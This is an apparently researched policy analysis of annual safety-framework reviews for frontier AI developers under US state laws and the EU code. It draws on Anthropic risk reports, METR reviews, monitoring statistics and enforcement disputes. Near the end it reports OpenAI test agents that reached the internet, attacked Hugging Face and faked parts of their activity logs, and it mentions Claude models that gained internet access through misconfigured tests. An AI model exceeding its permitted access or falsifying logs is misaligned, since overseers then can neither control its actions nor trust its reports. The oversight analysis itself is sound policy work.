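The August report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also covers how Anthropic reviews models before using them internally and how it monitors that use. The public can therefore read about some matters that an internal-use summary would disclose only to state officials. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in this report, less than six months after the previous one.

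METR's reviews of parts of these reports show why outside scrutiny matters. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated AI research. The original review found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. METR issued an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods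 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities needs checking more often than one that depends on strong safeguards, because it may stop being true with the next model.

For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". The review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have redacted it or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

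METR had much better access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. Anthropic had redefined its threshold for automated research twice earlier in the year, and the continuing doubt about whether its models had crossed it suggests that the threshold was still hard to apply.

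The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

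METR published its November review 113 days after the July cut-off. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

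## What a yearly interval catches and what it misses

With a fixed review date, a review begins even if nobody has noticed a problem. Event-triggered duties start only when someone recognises the event, and a framework can go wrong without any such event. But a year is a long time when models change every few months. Whether it is too long depends on how good the company's triggers are and which part of the framework is out of date.

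### Faults that set off no alarm

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons, one of its most important safeguards, had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models to produce training feedback. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the conversations never reached the company's review systems.

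Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent in this period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

No release, accident or test result marked the start of the gap, and without logs there was little to set off an incident trigger. A scheduled review could have found it by checking where each safeguard was actually running. However, Anthropic missed it in a risk report published in February 2026, about nine months into the gap. The company now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A fixed date ensures that a review takes place, but not that it covers the right systems. The EU code's framework assessment, which includes a check on adherence, is more likely than the US annual review to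 catch this kind of drift.

Rules can also go out of date while everyone follows them. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an early version of these filters. Its threshold for novel weapons compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both reference points become more dated over time. As attackers learn new techniques, a filter as strong as the original may give less protection in 2027 than it did at first, but the change will be too gradual to pin to a particular day.

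Missed deadlines are just as easy to overlook. Suppose a company commits in its framework to a new test for autonomous cyberattacks by the end of June, but the team responsible moves to another project. Nothing happens on 1 July to draw attention to the missing test. Anthropic's policy therefore requires each risk report to cover any missed goals and any departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The company must also discuss whether its decisions between reports to use new models internally still seem reasonable in light of new information.

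Finally, a company can write triggers only for problems it has imagined. For example, misconfigured cybersecurity tests gave Claude models access to the internet. As Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic did not notice the resulting intrusions until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. An open-ended review at a fixed date is one of the few ways to look for such problems without waiting for an accident at another company.

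### How long a change waits for review

A simple calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much the length of the interval matters. It does not estimate any company's performance.

If an event that makes part of a framework inadequate is equally likely to happen on any day between two scheduled reviews, the average delay before the next review is half the interval. That is about 183 days for yearly reviews and 46 days for quarterly ones.

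Now suppose the company also has triggers for early review. Let p be the share of changes that a trigger catches, d the number of days from the change to the early review, and T the number of days between scheduled reviews. The average wait is:

p × d + (1 − p) × T/2

If triggers catch 80 percent of changes and lead to a review after 30 days, the average wait under yearly review is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 182.5, or about 61 days. The table gives results for other cases, with d fixed at 30 days.

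| Share of changes that triggers catch | Average wait, yearly review | Average wait, quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 days | 46 days |
| 50 percent | 106 days | 38 days |
| 80 percent | 61 days | 33 days |
| 95 percent | 38 days | 31 days |

Good triggers make up for most of the disadvantage of a long interval. A company whose triggers catch 80 percent of changes would save only about 27 more days by moving from yearly to quarterly review, while doing four times as many scheduled reviews. But a company that reviews yearly needs to catch about 90 percent of changes early to match one that reviews quarterly and has no triggers. Shorter intervals therefore help most at companies with weak triggers, which under the US laws are the companies that chose to promise little in their frameworks.

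Changes that the triggers miss still wait an average of 183 days for review under a yearly schedule, and some wait almost a year. If the calendar-year reading of the US laws is correct, two reviews can be 727 days apart, and the average wait within that gap is 364 days. The missed changes may also be the most serious, since a company is most likely to miss what it did not foresee.

Some of the formula's simplifications make the waits look too long. It assumes that an early review covers only the change that triggered it, but a company that reviewed its whole framework each time would also find some changes its triggers had missed. The formula also ignores the chance that a scheduled review falls within the 30 days. Accounting for that chance lowers the averages in the 80 percent row to about 60 and 29 days.

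Other simplifications make the waits look too short. The formula assumes that every review succeeds, but Anthropic's February report did not. It also measures d from the change itself, while companies tend to count from when they recognise the change. For example, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

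A company can take much longer to notice a problem than to respond to it. In another case from the August report, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used them for work outside their assignments. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. If triggers catch 80 percent of changes and the rest wait for the yearly review, the average wait is 61 days when a company notices a typical change immediately and takes 30 days to start a review. The average rises to about 109 days if the company first takes 60 days to notice the change.

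The assumption that changes come at random is doubtful too, because a company chooses both its release dates and its review date. If it reviews its framework every December and launches its main model every January, each new model will be out for nearly a year before the next review, and the company will still comply with the law.

### How much changed in 2026

Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of how many changes can fall between two yearly reviews. The table counts two versions of one model as a single release when they differ only in their safeguards.

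| Model | Date in 2026 | Advance on Anthropic's earlier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early in the year | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early in the year | Presumably not |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or May | Presumably not |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, among models open to the general public |
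| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |

That makes ten releases, about half of which extended what Anthropic's models could do. The count comes mainly from the company's system cards. Anthropic lists the cards for the two 4.6 models without dates. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places the preview in April. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the date of Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November.

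Most of these releases gave Anthropic little reason to question its framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the company tested the model under its existing policy and found that it did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 report similar conclusions. By contrast, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September release, describes an advance in coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning. But a more capable model can still fit an old framework if the framework's writers expected one.

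A count of releases can also miss the changes that matter most. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several ordinary release cycles. By July, Anthropic also had an internal model, called Model 2 in its risk report, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic did not plan to release it.

Scores on public benchmarks rose even faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

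These scores show how quickly a hard test can become an easy one. They did not by themselves make any framework obsolete, because solving unfamiliar puzzles is not one of the dangers the state laws define. But if a company had adopted a similar test in January as its measure of autonomy, with a warning level of 50 percent, its models would have gone from nearly zero to well past that level before the next yearly review. Scores also depend on the test setup. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a framework that prescribed the standard setup would have understated its ability by about 30 points.

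The growing use of AI inside the companies is more directly relevant to their safeguards. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August. The February figure was under 1 percent. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded the degree of automation. No kind of work was fully autonomous. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because Claude graded its own use, but a moderate grading error would not explain such a large rise.

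A change like this can defeat a safeguard without affecting any threshold. In February a company in Anthropic's position could still have relied mainly on its researchers to notice when a model did something odd during their work. By August Anthropic's agents were making more than a billion decisions a month. Its automated monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or roughly 20,000. A different monitor marked about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of those went to a person. Anthropic could not have followed a framework that still required staff to check every action an agent took. These figures show how much a safeguard based on human attention can weaken in six months, but they do not show that Anthropic's own framework required such checks.

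METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. When progress speeds up, a year between reviews covers more change. Anthropic's policy gives an example: if effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, it grows 81-fold at double the rate. A company that wanted no more than ninefold growth between reviews would then need one every six months.

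The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

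Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research still applied after METR's finding, because the threshold is a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI, which METR was trying to measure. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic announced four days later that it had. The threshold went from unmet to met within three months, so a yearly review could easily have missed the change. Anthropic noticed because it and METR were measuring progress in the meantime.

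Cotra also argues that the speed-up in researchers' work must be much larger than the speed-up in progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI help does not directly increase. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast. If so, a yearly review covers about ten years of research labour at the old rate, but only about two years of progress.

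### Rules that outlast models

A well-written rule does not depend on any particular model. Anthropic's basic threshold for chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can significantly help people with ordinary technical training make and use them, a test that makes as much sense for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.6. The policy's changelog records no change to this threshold between February and July 2026, although Anthropic released five models after Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in that period. On this view, staff should apply the rules to every new model but review the rules themselves only occasionally.

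Reviewing the rules too often also causes problems. A company that rewrites its framework after each release may build a lasting rule around a feature that disappears in the next model. Ziosi describes a similar dilemma for governments, which risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Each review takes time from people who could be improving the tests, as Anthropic found with its old three-month evaluation cycle.

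A more serious worry is that frequent rewriting weakens commitments. An if-then rule is meant to make the company decide what it will do before it knows which model will cross the line. If the company reconsiders the rule whenever a model comes close, it will be deciding when commercial pressure is greatest. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

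Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows why this worry is reasonable. Until 26 May 2026, it covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons. It now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts they would otherwise need. In August, the company said that its models might provide significant uplift to people trying to develop these weapons but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company would have found it much harder to say that its models fell short.

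The revision came two weeks before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dates do not prove that those models prompted it, and the new wording describes the danger more precisely. Mowshowitz thinks a model substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the threshold now ignores other ways a model could help.

This is a good argument against letting companies rewrite their frameworks easily, but a weaker one for yearly review. The laws set a yearly minimum for reviews and let a company change its framework as often as it likes in between. Anthropic made this revision without waiting for a yearly deadline. A company can also review its rules every quarter without changing them. To protect commitments from convenient changes, a law would have to make them harder to weaken, however often companies review them.

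General rules also last partly because they leave the hardest questions open. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Someone still has to choose those evaluations, and they can go out of date while the policy stays the same. Because the evaluations are in another document, a reviewer who reads only the framework may conclude that nothing needs to change.

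### When thresholds and tests stop working

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation matters for safety frameworks because developers often use tests to show that a model is below a danger threshold. A low score on a hard task is good evidence that the model cannot do something more dangerous. Once a model passes the task, the developer loses that evidence, although the model may still be safe.

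Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had already saturated by the time of its February risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By August, the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered any improvement. The same problem affects CORE-Bench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from scoring about 20 percent on it in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. A framework that adopted CORE-Bench at the start of that period would have needed a new test soon after its first yearly review.

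Outside testers are also reaching the limits of what they can measure. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November post by METR researchers, also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

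The evidence that replaces a saturated test can be worse. In its February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A framework can therefore produce the right answer for a while after its tests have stopped working, which makes the problem easier to overlook.

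Different tests can also show different amounts of progress for the same model. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A company that relied only on the index could treat Model 2 as a minor update, but the research test suggests a much bigger change. The research test is also closer to the danger that the automated research threshold is meant to capture.

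A test can also become uninformative when the models have not improved. When Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft of the August report, Claude pointed out that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test during training may score well because it has memorized the answers, so staff could run the required test correctly and still learn little. The review took Claude 24 minutes, which suggests that AI could make frequent checks much faster. Relying on such checks alone would be unwise, since Claude noted its own conflict of interest in assessing other Claude models.

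Thresholds have also failed, though less often. Anthropic had to reword its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. A yearly review in January would have come too early for either revision, and the next one would have come after the company announced that it had met the threshold.

Saturated tests also weaken the triggers meant to compensate for a long interval. If a framework calls for an early review when a model crosses a threshold, but the test can no longer show whether it has, the review may never start. In the illustration above, if triggers catch 50 percent of changes instead of 80 percent, the average wait rises from 61 days to 106 under yearly review, but only from 33 days to 38 under quarterly review. A shorter interval is therefore most useful as protection against triggers that fail unnoticed.

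## Who checks that a review took place

A large frontier developer that skips its annual review breaks the law in all three states, but none of them penalizes the omission. Suppose a developer that is subject to the three state laws and has signed the EU code does no review in 2028, while a safety manager at another company spends one afternoon rereading the framework and records nothing. Neither company has to report this to anyone. Whether either faces consequences depends on what it has promised in its framework, what its staff disclose and, in Illinois, what an auditor finds.

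### What the penalties cover

California's penalty section, 22757.15, lists four grounds for a civil penalty (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Section 1427 of the New York State Senate bill lists the same four, and the Illinois General Assembly added a fifth.

| Ground for a penalty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
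| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failing to comply with the company's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing the independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Yes |
| Missing the annual review | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

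The state's attorney general brings the case, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

Some law firms describe California's penalties more broadly. O'Melveny writes that failure to comply with "the Act's requirements" can lead to penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By that description, a missed review could be penalized. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives failure to "publish or update" the framework as an example of a potential violation.

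An attorney general could defend Steptoe's reading by arguing that a framework is no longer a "compliant document" once the company should have updated it. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The company would reply that a framework complies if it covers the ten required topics, however old it is. The company has the better argument if it merely skipped the review, because a review might have changed nothing. The attorney general's argument is stronger if the framework describes tests that the company no longer runs.

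California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another route. It prohibits unlawful business practices, and courts let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. SB 53 expressly does not limit remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to do the missing review. SB 53's $1 million penalty would still be unavailable.

### When the framework promises a review

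The most promising way to penalise a skipped review is to show that the company broke its own framework. Whether that is possible depends on the framework's wording. The table applies four hypothetical promises to the two companies in the example.

| Promise in the framework | No review in 2028 | One afternoon's rereading |
|---|---|---|
| "We will complete a full review every calendar year and report the findings to our board" | Breach | Breach, because the board received no report |
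| "We will review this framework as often as the law requires" | Probably a breach | Depends on what a court thinks a "review" is |
| "We review this framework periodically" | Hard to prove after one missed year | Probably no breach |
| "We may revisit this framework as the technology develops" | No breach | No breach |

A company might include the second promise as boilerplate, thinking it harmless, but the promise would add a penalty of up to $1 million to a duty that otherwise has none. The third promise gives an attorney general a reasonable case only after a long gap between reviews. After three years without a review, the company would already have broken the statute three times.

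OpenAI's promise of an assessment at least once every 12 months is one of the firmer ones. If the company completed no assessment by the end of 2026, it would breach its own framework and could face a penalty. Google DeepMind's promise of a yearly review would have the same effect if its Frontier Safety Framework serves as its framework under California law.

From January 2027, a journalist or state official can ask any covered company whether it completed its 2026 review, and the ban on false statements would apply to the answer. A company that falsely claimed to have done a review its framework never promised could argue that the claim was not about compliance with the framework. But California also bans false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that ban would probably cover the claim.

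### How a skipped review could come to light

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a particular problem for the annual review, because journalists can compare a model's published test results with the framework but have nothing to check if a company publishes nothing about its review.

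An employee is therefore the person most likely to report a missed review. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the act and who report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection covers reports of any violation, including a missed review, which the penalty section does not cover. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, with an exception for reports that accuse one of them.

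*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed its protection from any employee to only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This matters less for the annual review than for some other violations, because the people who would notice a missing review mostly work on safety. A company lawyer or a member of the communications team might also know, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Illinois has similar protections for covered employees, but New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

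The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been hiring staff who could follow up on such reports. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) quotes him in February saying that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, describes plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the tips from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The public might learn from it that someone had reported a skipped review, but not at which company.

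### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large frontier developer in Illinois must "annually retain" an outside party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains all the framework duties, including the annual review. The audit is therefore the first outside check in any of the three states on whether a review took place. DLA Piper (2026) calls the audit provisions the "prominent exception" among three otherwise very similar laws.

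New York's amended RAISE Act contains no audit clause, although Capitol News Illinois reported that the state requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These restrictions would make it harder to audit complicated test results, but they should not prevent an auditor from checking whether a review took place. An auditor can ask for the minutes, the date, the names of the reviewers and the evidence they read. The act does not require companies to record their reviews, so the best reason to keep a record may be that an auditor could ask for this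 information.

Under the independence rules, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the results. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the act does not limit how many years in a row the same firm can audit it. It also does not specify whether fees for other services count as a financial interest. A consulting firm that helped write a framework might therefore argue that it can audit compliance with that framework, although the report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest of the staff involved.

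The audit report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the role of senior staff
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed such conflicts
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
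- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. A company could legitimately redact details of its security systems, but it would find it hard to justify redacting the absence of a review as a trade secret. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review of its risk report.

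The first audits may end before a company's first yearly review is due. If a company retains its auditor in February 2028 and receives the report in June, it still has until the end of December to carry out its first review under Illinois law, so the auditor can report only that the review is not yet due. A skipped 2028 review might then not appear until the second audit report, in 2029. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires companies to retain an auditor each year, and the 30 days begin only when the company receives the report.

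An auditor will find it harder to judge the company whose manager spent an afternoon on its review, because the audit checks compliance and the act does not define "review". A cautious auditor might accept the manager's account, while a stricter one might describe the lack of any record as a weakness in internal controls. Either way, readers of the published report could learn how little work the company had done.

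Oddly, Illinois law also allows a penalty when a company misses its audit, but not when the audit merely finds that the company skipped its review. That finding gives the attorney general published evidence of a breach, but seeking a penalty still requires one of the other grounds. The company must nevertheless explain itself to its customers, investors and staff.

### The audit clause California removed

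An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to retain an independent auditor at least annually from 1 January 2030, according to the successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its "safety and security protocol", as the bill then called a framework, and reported any substantial noncompliance during the previous year. Legislators removed the audit clause before they renamed the protocol a frontier AI framework.

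Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. That lobbying is a plausible reason the audit was dropped. Governor Newsom had also already vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with yearly audits.

The deleted clause was better than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the auditor would have sent a summary directly to the attorney general within 30 days of finishing. But the summary would have been exempt from public records requests, so outsiders might never have seen it. The audit would also have covered compliance with the company's protocol, not with the statute, so a company whose protocol promised no review could have skipped one without giving the auditor anything to report. The Illinois audit avoids this gap and starts two years earlier.

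### Whether qualified auditors exist

Supporters of the Illinois law see the audit as an ordinary safeguard for a powerful technology. At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He argued that the government had built safeguards for each of those technologies so that people could trust them.

The comparison with car inspection is less helpful on who will do the work. A car inspector applies detailed standards, but each AI developer writes its own framework. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing, but does not name any standard written for frontier AI. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting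 firm could meet the experience requirement by hiring a few specialists, even if most of its audit team had never tested a model.

Ziosi argues that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that the state does not yet have a mature supply of outside assessors. OpenAI appears to want common rules for the field. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company supports bills that would create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors.

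The shortage matters more for checking whether a company tested its models as its framework requires, which may take expertise like METR's that few organisations have. Checking whether a review took place requires mostly ordinary audit skills. It is harder to judge a review that took place on time, with full minutes, but overlooked a test that every recent model passes. An auditor without technical knowledge would probably approve it, and even an expert might hesitate to call it a breach of a law that sets no standard for reviews.

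### New York's power to make rules

New York can fill some of these gaps without another vote of the legislature. The new office in the Department of Financial Services has general power to make rules implementing the act, and it can also consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act gives several examples, such as requiring companies to send their frameworks to the office.

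The office could use this power to require a short yearly statement with the date of the review, the names of those responsible and the main conclusions. Failing to transmit a required document is already a ground for a penalty, and that would cover a company that did not send the statement. Making a false statement would probably also be a ground. The office could therefore penalize a skipped review indirectly, although a company might argue in court that a document required only by a rule is not required "under this article".

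Such a rule would also help with empty reviews. If the office required companies to list the evidence they had considered, the manager who spent an afternoon rereading the framework would have almost nothing to list. The company would have to disclose how little it had considered, invent evidence and risk a penalty, or do a better review.

Large developers will fund this work, because they must pay the office's operating costs in proportionate shares. The office can also impose some penalties itself after a hearing, including $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file the required statement of its ownership and contacts. Unless the office makes a rule, New York's penalty for failing to carry out a safety review will be less clear.

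California's Office of Emergency Services has much less authority. SB 53 lets it designate federal rules that can substitute for the state's incident reporting, but does not give it a general power to add requirements for frameworks. The Illinois act does not give its agency a general rulemaking power either.

### The EU AI Office

In the EU, both companies in the example would have broken a commitment in the code. One did no framework assessment, and the other spent an afternoon rereading, which could hardly have covered both adequacy and adherence. The AI Office might not notice either failure unless it asked, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require companies to answer. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a formal request for information or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that falsely claimed to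 have done an assessment could therefore be fined even if skipping the assessment did not itself breach the Act.

The potential fines are also much larger than in the United States. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent is €300 million. But the Commission could fine a company over a missed assessment only if there were a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission appears not to have fined any company over a missed framework assessment by early December 2026.

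### Allegations and lawsuits in 2026

No company can have missed a yearly deadline under the state laws yet, because the first falls at the end of 2026. The public disputes so far concern other duties, but they show that the promises in a framework may be hard to enforce.

The earliest dispute began in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the model was the first OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for a model in that category, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

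OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

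The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that its model lacked autonomy, since the company admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

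OpenAI's explanation is possible, but the order of events counts against it. As the Midas Project also argued, a company that finds its rule ambiguous should settle the meaning before it has a model the rule might cover. A good review could have found the problem earlier. The dispute also shows the limits of penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks. If a company can defend itself by calling a fairly specific safeguard ambiguous, an attorney general will have even more trouble enforcing a promise to review the framework "periodically".

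A much larger case followed in the autumn, over an incident in July. AI agents in an OpenAI test had gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident showed a need for stronger alignment, protections and monitoring. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it less clear that the law did not apply, because a model deceiving its developer can sometimes count as a critical safety incident. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

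California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. When he announced the subpoena, he said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

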